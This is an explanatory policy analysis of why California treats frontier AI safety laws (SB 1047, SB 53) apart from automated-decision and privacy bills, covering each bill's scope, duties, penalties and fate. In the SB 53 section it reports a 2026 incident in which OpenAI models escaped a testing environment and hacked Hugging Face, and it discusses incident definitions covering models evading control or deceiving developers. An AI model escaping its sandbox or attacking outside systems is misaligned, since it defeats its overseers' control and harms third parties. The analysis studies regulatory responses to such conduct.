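# Why California Regulates Frontier AI Safety Separately from Automated Decisions and Privacy

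## The measures, the lawmaking process and the competing explanations

California regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through dozens of narrow laws rather than a single broad one. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, counts 18 that the state enacted in 2024, on subjects from election deepfakes to the use of AI in messages to patients, and calls the state's AI laws a patchwork. Two groups of these measures address very different dangers and have developed separately.

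The frontier safety measures, SB 1047 of 2024 and SB 53 of 2025, address catastrophic harm from frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models. California law identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", its term for a risk of mass death, mass injury or very large property damage arising in certain listed ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. SB 1047's corresponding term was "critical harm".

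The automated-decision measures cover AI that makes or assists decisions about individuals. Most of the bills use the term automated decision system (ADS) for software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment about people. A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, education or health care. Several of the bills target algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system leads to unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for people in legally protected groups. They place duties on the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it on or for people. Automated decisions can also be wrong without being discriminatory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331* (2023), an analysis of the earliest of these bills, recounts how an error-prone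 system in Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015.

One product can fall under both groups of measures. If an employer uses a frontier model to help choose which workers to dismiss, SB 53 governs the company that developed the model, while a 2026 law, SB 947, governs the employer. California could have covered both the developer and the employer in one statute. It may have kept them separate on principle, because of the bargaining around each bill, or because of the habits of the institutions that handled the bills.

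### The nine measures

Bills that begin in the Assembly carry the letters AB, and bills that begin in the Senate carry SB.

| Measure | Year | Author | Harm addressed | Regulated party | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier safety** | | | | | |
| SB 1047 | 2024 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Critical harm from frontier models | Developers of the most powerful models | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| SB 53 | 2025 | Wiener | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Signed September 29, 2025 |
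| **Automated decisions** | | | | | |
| AB 331 | 2023 | Asm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Held in committee May 2023; died January 31, 2024 |
| AB 2930 | 2024 | Bauer-Kahan | Algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Died on the Senate floor, August 31, 2024 |
| SB 7 (No Robo Bosses Act) | 2025 | Sen. Jerry McNerney | Undisclosed or unreviewed automated decisions at work | Employers | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |
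| AB 1018 | 2025–26 | Bauer-Kahan | Biased or undisclosed automation in consequential decisions | Developers and deployers | Paused September 2025; died August 2026 |
| SB 947 | 2026 | McNerney | Automated discipline and firing without human review | Employers | Signed September 30, 2026; operative July 1, 2027 |
| Civil Rights Council rules | 2025 | California Civil Rights Council | Employment discrimination through automated systems | Employers | In effect October 1, 2025 |
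| CPPA rules | 2025 | California Privacy Protection Agency | Significant decisions about consumers without notice or choice | Businesses under the state privacy law | Final September 2025 |

The Legislature had no frontier safety bill when AB 331 had its first hearing in April 2023, so the separation needs explaining only from 2024, when legislators considered AB 2930 and SB 1047 in the same months. Both bills failed, about four weeks apart. AB 2930 stalled in the Senate on the last night of the session, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September, as Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) reports.

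MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025) describes a reversal in the fortunes of the two groups. In late 2024, broad bills on algorithmic discrimination seemed about to spread because Colorado had just enacted one, while advocates of frontier safety had just lost in California. A year later, Newsom had signed SB 53 and no state had followed Colorado. The reversal holds only for statutes, since two California agencies finished rules on automated decisions in the same year. It also does not fit 2026, when Newsom signed SB 947, a workplace bill, while the much broader AB 1018 failed.

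The legislators are less clearly divided than the laws. In 2026 Bauer-Kahan and McNerney, who wrote the automated-decision bills, each also carried a bill on outside review of AI. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes both. Bauer-Kahan's bill would create a registry of AI auditors, and McNerney's would have a state agency qualify independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the risk of large AI models.

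### How a bill passes or stalls

A bill must pass both the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate. In each house, the Rules Committee refers it to a policy committee, which specializes in a subject such as labor, privacy or the judiciary. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* describes double referral, in which a bill whose subject exceeds one policy committee's jurisdiction goes to two, and both must approve it. SB 947 went to the Senate's labor committee and then its privacy committee, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026).

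Bills that cost the state money go to one of the legislature's two appropriations committees. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the committee may put the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills that it later passes, amends or kills together. *CA Legislative Explainer* (Micheli, 2024) describes this procedure as unique to the two committees. AB 331 had survived two committee votes before it reached the suspense file, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*. The bill-tracking service Plural shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on the suspense file on May 17, 2023 and held it there the next day, and that the bill formally died the following January under a constitutional deadline.

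The suspense file makes lawmakers' motives hard to reconstruct. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices* covers a round in which the committees decided hundreds of bills in one day, including more than 30 on technology and AI, and killed many without explanation.

A bill that clears its committees can still stall on the floor. The California State Assembly's *Glossary* defines the inactive file as the bills that are ready for a floor vote but dormant. Whether a bill moved there dies depends on when in the two-year session the move happens. The legislative year ends in mid-September in odd-numbered years and on August 31 in even-numbered ones. AB 2930 went to the inactive file on August 31, 2024, so it died. AB 1018 went there on September 13, 2025, halfway through its session, and became a two-year bill, which carries over from the first year to the second.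 The *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office called this a pause. The Senate revived the bill on August 21, 2026, according to FastDemocracy, with amendments that the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) says narrowed it substantially. The bill still missed the August 31 deadline.

According to the official histories, Senator Thomas Umberg asked for the move on AB 2930, and Senator Scott Wiener, who authored SB 53, asked for the one on AB 1018. An Assembly author has to designate a senator to manage a bill on the Senate floor, and that senator may be passing on the author's request, so the requests probably shouldn't be read as hostility. The entries do not show who wanted either bill stopped.

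The governor can veto a bill, and the Legislature needs two thirds of each house to override him. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and SB 7, and each bill's author introduced a lighter version the next year that Newsom signed. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) calls SB 53 a "streamlined successor" to SB 1047. SB 947 dropped SB 7's rules on hiring, pay and scheduling and kept only those on discipline and dismissal. The enacted texts in both groups therefore reflect what Newsom would accept.

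### The single-subject rule

Article IV, section 9 of the state constitution might seem to fully explain why California regulates these areas separately. As printed in Justia's *California Constitution*, it reads: "A statute shall embrace but one subject, which shall be expressed in its title." Any part of a statute outside the subject in its title is void. Micheli explains that the rule is meant to keep legislators from hiding provisions in a sprawling bill, and some people argue that it also stops them from tying unpopular measures to popular ones.

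The single-subject rule probably does not forbid one law on both catastrophe and discrimination. Under the test described by Micheli (2025), a bill's provisions must be "reasonably germane" to the topic in its title, and "artificial intelligence" could plausibly cover both. SB 53 is itself fairly mixed. According to Latham & Watkins, it includes safety duties for developers, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The rule also applies to each statute separately, so it would not have stopped the Legislature from passing two bills with matching definitions and cross-references. It gives drafters a reason to keep bills narrow, but that is much weaker than a requirement to address catastrophe and discrimination in separate laws.

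### Agency rules and the 2020 mandate

State agencies also make law by writing regulations, but only when a statute authorizes them to. They must generally announce a proposal, consider public comments and submit the resulting regulation to the Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether it complies with the rulemaking statute.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) gets its authority from a ballot measure. The Legislature passed a consumer privacy act in 2018, and in 2020 about 56 percent of voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the act and created the CPPA to enforce it. According to CSET, the measure also prevented the Legislature from weakening the act by amendment. Proposition 24 directed the agency to write rules on automated decisions. The agency uses the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that makes or replaces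 human decisions using personal information. This definition differs from the definitions of ADS in the bills.

Voters approved the CPPA's mandate two years before the release of ChatGPT and more than three years before SB 1047, so the agency's work on automated decisions cannot have begun as part of a plan to divide AI regulation. The mandate concerned consumers and their personal information and did not call for rules about biological weapons. The Civil Rights Council also worked from an existing statute, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which prohibits employment discrimination whether or not a computer is involved.

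### Three explanations and what each predicts

The explanation most favorable to the state is principled design, meaning that lawmakers or their advisers judged that the two dangers need different laws and separated them on purpose. That judgment would be defensible because catastrophes are rare and the company that trains a model is well placed to prevent them, whereas discrimination in hiring happens one applicant at a time and depends heavily on how an employer uses the software. If design explains the separation, there should be a record of the reasoning from before the drafting began. The laws should also fit together without gaps or duplication and contain clauses that coordinate them.

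According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer who complies with the bill's notice requirements need not, with some exceptions, comply with substantially similar ones in other state laws. By contrast, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) found "significant overlap" between AB 2930 and existing privacy provisions. But both examples concern how automated-decision measures fit together. Evidence about the division between discrimination and catastrophic risk would have to mention both, as would a memo from before 2024 that proposed to treat them separately.

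If coalition politics is the explanation, each bill covers what its supporters could agree on and its opponents could not block. A bill's scope should then change under opposition, and the two groups of measures should have different backers. There are early signs of this. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of AB 331 lists the regional conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, among the supporters and nineteen business associations among the opponents. By CSET's account, most of the AI companies that SB 1047 would have covered had major reservations about it, while some prominent AI researchers supported it. Unions pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills in 2026, including SB 947, and warned that his choices would affect their support for any presidential run. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that they won on seven.

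However, the measures would probably have different backers even if lawmakers had separated them on principle, since people organize around the dangers that worry them. To show that politics kept the two subjects apart, it would be much better to find a case in which someone proposed joining them but gave up the idea to keep allies or placate opponents. Shifts in scope have a similar weakness, because they can show that lobbying slightly narrowed a discrimination bill without explaining why that bill never dealt with catastrophe.

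If institutional habit explains the separation, nobody had to decide on it. Workplace bills go to labor committees, a privacy agency writes privacy rules, and legislators reintroduce last year's bill with changes. After a few years, the state has separate bodies of law. If this is right, the record should contain little or no debate about a joint law, and each measure should take its concepts from its own predecessors. As a small piece of supporting evidence, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) opens with the same sentence as the committee's analysis of AB 331 a year earlier. SB 7 began in the labor committee of each house, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 7*. The weakness of this explanation is that it predicts little or no debate, which could also have other causes, including the suspense file and private negotiation.

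These explanations can all be partly true, and their importance can vary by measure. Habit could have led different people to handle the two subjects, lobbying could have reinforced the separation, and officials could then have come to see real merit in it. A good argument for separate laws therefore does not show what caused the separation, especially when an official makes the argument after the texts are written. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that Newsom cited overlap with the CPPA's new rules when he vetoed SB 7. That overlap may well explain the veto, but it cannot explain why the Legislature and the agency were both writing rules for workplace decisions, because SB 7 was already in committee in April 2025, five months before the agency's rules were final.

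## What SB 1047 and SB 53 cover

If lawmakers deliberately separated catastrophe from discrimination, they most likely did so in the frontier bills' definitions of critical harm and catastrophic risk, because almost every duty in those bills depends on these definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed before Newsom vetoed it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the same bill in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and the enacted version of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

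### Which models and companies the bills reach

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which were models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose training computation cost more than $100 million at average market prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data), for which the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds by regulation.

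SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops its cost test. The total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

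None of these tests concerns what people use a model for. Neither bill covers hiring software, regardless of how many applicants it screens, unless it runs on a frontier model. In that case, the duties fall on the company that developed the model. Computing power is an imperfect proxy for catastrophic risk. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that addressing it might require another law.

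### Duties and penalties

SB 1047's central provision would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully. Before release, it had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026, and an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

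SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must address, including cybersecurity for unreleased models and the use of outside evaluators, but mostly lets the company decide what to do about each. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. In principle, a company could release a dangerous model without violating SB 53 if its framework allowed the release and it described the risks truthfully.

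The Attorney General is the main enforcer under both bills, but the penalties differ greatly. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused death, bodily harm, property harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions and damages, including punitive damages. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity.

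SB 53, as enacted, has no higher fine for repeat offenders. It exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about them. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, a summary from the Australian research center USSC, gets both points wrong. It gives a maximum fine of $10 million for repeated violations and describes incident reports as going to the authorities and then to the public.

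Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General cannot use it to penalize a smaller company that ignores these duties.

SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will therefore rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 covered employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical harm. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower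 Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, still protects other employees.

### The definitions of harm

The two definitions differ in almost every element.

| Element | SB 1047: critical harm | SB 53: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties", with no number given | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people |
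| Harm to property | At least $500 million in damage, for cyberattacks and other crimes | More than $1 billion in damage or loss |
| Number of events | No limit; a series of cyberattacks can count together | A single incident |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use that results in mass casualties | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | On any target, by a model without meaningful human oversight |
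| Other crimes | Any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Not listed separately | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Anything else | Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity | Nothing |

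Under SB 53, the risk must be foreseeable and material. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. A risk must therefore meet several conditions, which differ in how much they help exclude discrimination and privacy harms.

A biased hiring system could reject a million applicants without causing any deaths or serious injuries, so it would not meet the threshold even if the Legislature had set it at one person.

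SB 53 covers death, serious injury and loss of property, but not a lost opportunity, unequal treatment or the exposure of someone's medical history. Because the statute defines property as "tangible or intangible", a lawyer might argue that stolen personal data is intangible property. The argument seems much weaker for a job that the applicant never had. Even if a court accepted it, the losses from one incident would have to exceed $1 billion.

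The single-incident condition is a further obstacle, since discrimination usually accumulates over many separate decisions. Michigan's faulty unemployment system, for example, made its false accusations over about two years. The condition might still be met, because someone could describe a faulty software update as one incident with many victims.

The list of conduct excludes ordinary discrimination. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly isn't helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or committing one of the four listed crimes. If it does what the employer bought it to do, it isn't evading anyone's control either. If more than 50 patients died because a hospital's biased system sent them to the back of the queue, the number and type of loss might satisfy the definition, but the conduct still would not. Removing the casualty and dollar thresholds would therefore leave biased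 decisions outside SB 53. To cover them, the Legislature would have to add to the list of conduct and, in most cases, to the types of loss.

Privacy is a little different because the list includes cyberattacks and theft. If a frontier model broke into a company without human oversight and stole personal records, the risk could count as catastrophic, but only because of the property loss, which would have to exceed $1 billion. Using a frontier model to build intrusive profiles of millions of people would not meet the definition, even if it broke privacy law.

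SB 53 also has express exclusions. A model's output doesn't count if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count, nor does harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion. None of these exclusions mentions discrimination or privacy, which didn't need excluding because the main definition already leaves out nearly all such harms.

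SB 1047 probably would not have covered discrimination, even though its last category, "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, makes the bill look more open. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like those already listed, and everything else on this list involves mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The words "public safety and security" also support this narrower reading. The category would have been more useful for an unforeseen physical disaster, such as a model causing a long power failure without a cyberattack or a crime.

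SB 1047's wider list of crimes might have mattered slightly more for privacy. California's Penal Code makes it a crime to eavesdrop intentionally on confidential conversations, so a model that did this with limited human oversight could have met the conduct test, but it would still have had to cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage. SB 53 removed both this route and the residual category, which made the law much less flexible about new kinds of catastrophe but barely moved the boundary with discrimination and privacy. The Department of Technology's yearly review won't reopen the list, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not catastrophic risk.

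### Links to other laws

Neither bill mentions discrimination or refers to the automated-decision measures. Their main connection to the rest of California law is a general clause, nearly identical in both, that imposes the bill's duties in addition to those under other law and preserves existing rights and remedies. Complying with SB 53 therefore gives a developer no defense against a discrimination or privacy claim. The clause prevents SB 53 from displacing the other laws but does not coordinate it with them. For instance, the laws share no definitions, and a developer cannot use one risk assessment to satisfy two of them.

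SB 1047 had two provisions with small links to civil rights and privacy, neither of which is in SB 53. Its whistleblower section preserved employees' protections under section 12964.5 of the Government Code, a part of the Fair Employment and Housing Act that limits agreements silencing workers about unlawful conduct such as harassment. It also let operators of computing clusters set reasonable requirements to avoid collecting customers' personal information unnecessarily. Both provisions addressed side effects of the bill's own requirements, and neither required developers to check whether a model discriminates or invades privacy.

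SB 1047's proposed nine-member Board of Frontier Models suggests the same focus. The bill reserved one seat each for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It reserved none for an expert in civil rights or privacy, though the legislative appointees could have had that background.

SB 53 does more to coordinate with other levels of government. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then meet its state reporting duty by following the federal standard. SB 53 also overrides local laws adopted since January 1, 2025 that are specifically about frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, so a city's rule on biased hiring software would remain in force. These clauses count slightly against the idea that the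 division was carefully designed, because the drafters knew how to coordinate overlapping rules and did so only for catastrophic risk. A defender of the design explanation could reply that two laws with so little overlap don't need coordinating.

### SB 53 in operation

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows the state to penalize a company that departs from its own. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this has worked, because incident reports are confidential and the first annual summaries from the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General are not due until January 1, 2027.

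The best-known test of the law came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain the officials' answer. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and so does loss of control over a model. A third kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage doesn't easily fit any of these. The fourth kind requires no actual harm, but the model must deceive its developer to subvert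 the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 1047 might well have required a report of the hack. Its definition of a safety incident included a covered model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called the gap in SB 53 a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

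Newsom responded on September 18 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which required the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. The agency had to consider whether large frontier developers should host independent verification organizations inside their labs, and whether such organizations should check the developers' frameworks and risk assessments. It also had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent cases. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order also set 2027 deadlines for implementing that month's new laws on AI verifiers and auditors.

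Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which the state released on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

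Some of these ideas go further than SB 1047. That bill required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and to describe when they would do so, but it gave no agency the power to order a shutdown. The Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction. As of the November announcement, these ideas were still recommendations.

The recommendations in the governor's summary all concern safety and control, and none adds discrimination or privacy to the frontier law. The September order's preamble mentions civil rights and privacy only to describe other measures, including a March 2026 order on how the state buys and uses AI. So the administration kept frontier safety separate from discrimination and privacy even when it considered rewriting much of SB 53.

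That persistence is equally consistent with a principled choice and with officials fixing the law they already had. The wording of SB 53 does not reveal the motive either. Lawmakers could have written its list of conduct because they believed discrimination needs its own statute, because they wanted to avoid a fight with industry, or because they revised SB 1047 without thinking about discrimination at all. An omission from SB 53 also does not show that lawmakers deliberately left a harm to another law, since the definitions did not cover a rogue AI hack that the bill's author thought they should have covered.

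## What the automated-decision bills cover

If lawmakers planned the separation, the automated-decision bills should cover the harms that SB 53 leaves out. They should also settle whether a company that makes a general-purpose model is responsible when someone else uses it to judge people, which SB 53 does not address.

Only one of the five bills, SB 947, is law. Newsom signed it with three other workplace measures, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The other four failed, and the Legislature did not override Newsom's veto of SB 7.

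To compare the bills, suppose an AI company sells access to a frontier model to any business that wants it. A vendor builds a hiring product on the model. For each applicant, the product sends the model a résumé and a job description, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. An employer with 500 workers buys the product and rejects everyone who scores below 60, but the model gives older applicants lower scores. The AI company trained the model, the vendor wrote the instructions and the employer chose the cutoff, so each of them could plausibly have done something about the bias.

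### AB 331 and AB 2930

The broadest of the bills was the July 3, 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), which later amendments narrowed. That version covered decisions with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life, in fields including employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, finance, child protection, criminal justice, legal services and voting. It applied to both a school's cheating detector and a parole board's risk score.

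The main duty was an impact assessment, a written evaluation of what a tool does and whom it might harm. A developer had to complete one before offering a tool to potential deployers, and a deployer before first using it. Both had to repeat it every year. A deployer could skip the assessment before first use if it used the tool as the developer intended, made no substantial modifications, and had documentation of the developer's assessment. Each assessment had to cover the tool's purpose, the personal information it processed, and the risk of discrimination against legally protected groups. A deployer also had to describe whether a less discriminatory method could serve the same purpose. Deployers with fewer than 55 employees were exempt unless their tool had affected at least 1,000 people in the previous year.

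The remaining duties depended on what each company could know. Developers had to tell deployers about a tool's known limitations, the type of data used to train it and how they had evaluated it. Deployers, who dealt with the people affected, had to tell them in advance that a tool was in use and what characteristics it measured. After a decision, deployers had to explain the main factors behind it and let the person correct wrong data. People had a right to opt out only when a decision rested solely on the tool's output and an alternative was technically feasible.

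AB 2930's ban on algorithmic discrimination depended on companies' own assessments. If a deployer's assessment identified a "reasonable risk" of discrimination, the deployer could not use the tool until it had mitigated the risk. A developer could not offer the tool if its assessment found such a risk under conditions likely to occur in California. This gave companies some reason to assess their tools less thoroughly. The California Legislature's earlier *Assembly Bill No. 331* (2023), as amended on April 13, 2023, would have prohibited deployers from using a tool in a way that contributed to algorithmic discrimination, regardless of what any assessment had found, and would have let individuals sue from 2026.

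Under AB 2930, only the Attorney General, local government lawyers and the state's Civil Rights Department could sue. Courts could impose a penalty of $25,000 per violation, but only for algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination in terms of discrimination that other laws already prohibit, whereas AB 331 had covered any "unjustified" difference in treatment or impact. AB 2930 would therefore mostly have helped people find illegal bias earlier, without making more kinds of bias illegal.

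The bill's rule for developers closely resembles the central rule of SB 1047. Both bills required a company to evaluate its product in advance and keep it off the market if the risk was too high. A single assessment could have had separate parts on critical harm and discrimination. The need for different expertise is therefore a better argument for separate laws than the need for different kinds of regulation, since testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon has little in common with comparing rejection rates by age.

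### AB 1018

AB 1018 was much weaker by the time it died. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) describes a July 2025 version that required developers to evaluate their systems, made developers and large-scale deployers hire outside auditors, and let people opt out. The last version, dated August 28, 2026 and reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), had none of these requirements. (The summary in bill tracker GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still lists impact assessments among the developer's duties, but the bill text on the same page does not.) The last version also did not prohibit discrimination, and only clarified that it did not authorize discrimination that other laws prohibit.

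The remaining provisions mainly gave people a right to learn about an unfavorable decision and contest it. The bill covered employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, government benefits and insurance. Before finalizing a decision, a deployer had to give notice that it was using a covered system, but a general statement on its website or an automatic reply was enough.

The more detailed duties applied only after an "adverse outcome", in which the deployer denied, ended or materially reduced someone's access to an opportunity or service, or offered terms so much worse than other people's that they were likely to limit access. The deployer then had 30 days to send the person a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person could ask for more information, including which personal characteristics the system had assessed, which factors had disproportionately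 affected the result and whether a human had reviewed it. Deployers with more than 25 employees also had to let the person correct wrong information and appeal. The bill did not require a human to decide the appeal.

An exception for automated résumé sorting would have let a deployer skip the notice of an adverse outcome if the system had sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications". In discrimination law, that phrase usually refers to the rare cases in which an employer may lawfully require, say, a particular sex for a job. The drafters more likely meant genuine job requirements, in which case the exception would have covered much of what hiring software does. Rejected applicants would still have had the rights to correct information and to appeal, but they would not have received the notice explaining those rights.

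Developers had much less to do than deployers. When selling or licensing a covered system to a potential deployer, a developer had to provide instructions for each use it approved, explain whether and when the deployer could fine-tune the system, and supply any technical information the deployer needed to comply. A deployer could take on "the responsibilities of a developer", for instance by using a system on more than 6,000 people in three years for a purpose the developer had not approved. That rule made sense when developers had to assess their systems for bias, but it would have achieved very little in the last version, since a company that builds or adapts a system for itself has nobody to instruct.

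Only the Attorney General could have enforced the bill, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company would usually have had 60 days to fix a violation, if it was fixable, before the Attorney General could sue. Companies that knowingly broke the law, or had done so before, could have lost this grace period.

### SB 7 and SB 947

The two No Robo Bosses bills place duties only on employers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), the version that Newsom vetoed, would have required employers to give 30 days' written notice before they began using an ADS for decisions about pay, schedules, promotion, discipline and other conditions of work. It would also have required them to keep a list of every ADS in use and to tell job applicants if an ADS would be used in the hiring decision. It would have barred them from using customer ratings as the only or main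 input to an ADS for employment decisions.

SB 947 has no notice before use and no rules on hiring. Its rules on discipline and dismissal depend on how heavily the employer relies on the software:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on an ADS.
- If the employer relies *primarily* on an ADS, a human must corroborate the decision. An employer that can't corroborate the output, or whose reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, may not use it.
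- If the ADS plays a smaller part than that, the employer has no duty to corroborate the decision or give notice.

According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state bans sole reliance. In practice, the ban requires a human check, but the check need not be very independent, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data the software used to produce it. For example, if a warehouse system recommends firing someone for slow work, a manager could look at the system's own record of that person's speed and agree.

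An employer that relies primarily on an ADS for a decision must tell the employee so in a separate written notice when it makes the decision. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the ADS used. SB 7 would have given them a copy of the past year's data.

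SB 947 does not define "primarily", so employers have an incentive to describe the software as one factor among several. The bill partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an ADS in a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. "Deactivation", which usually means cutting off a gig worker's account, seems to be left over from earlier versions of the bill. According to the digests at CalMatters, those versions covered the "deactivation" of "workers", and amendments narrowed this to the "termination" of "employees". An employer might argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal, but the same sentence also refers to termination, which suggests that it does.

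SB 947 also prohibits using an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". For example, an employer might use software to predict which workers will join a union drive and then cut their shifts. Tobey and colleagues call this provision unique and broadly worded. It protects a broad range of rights, but because of the word "and", an employer that only makes the prediction probably doesn't violate it. SB 7 was broader in this respect, since it listed identifying, profiling, predicting *or* taking adverse action.

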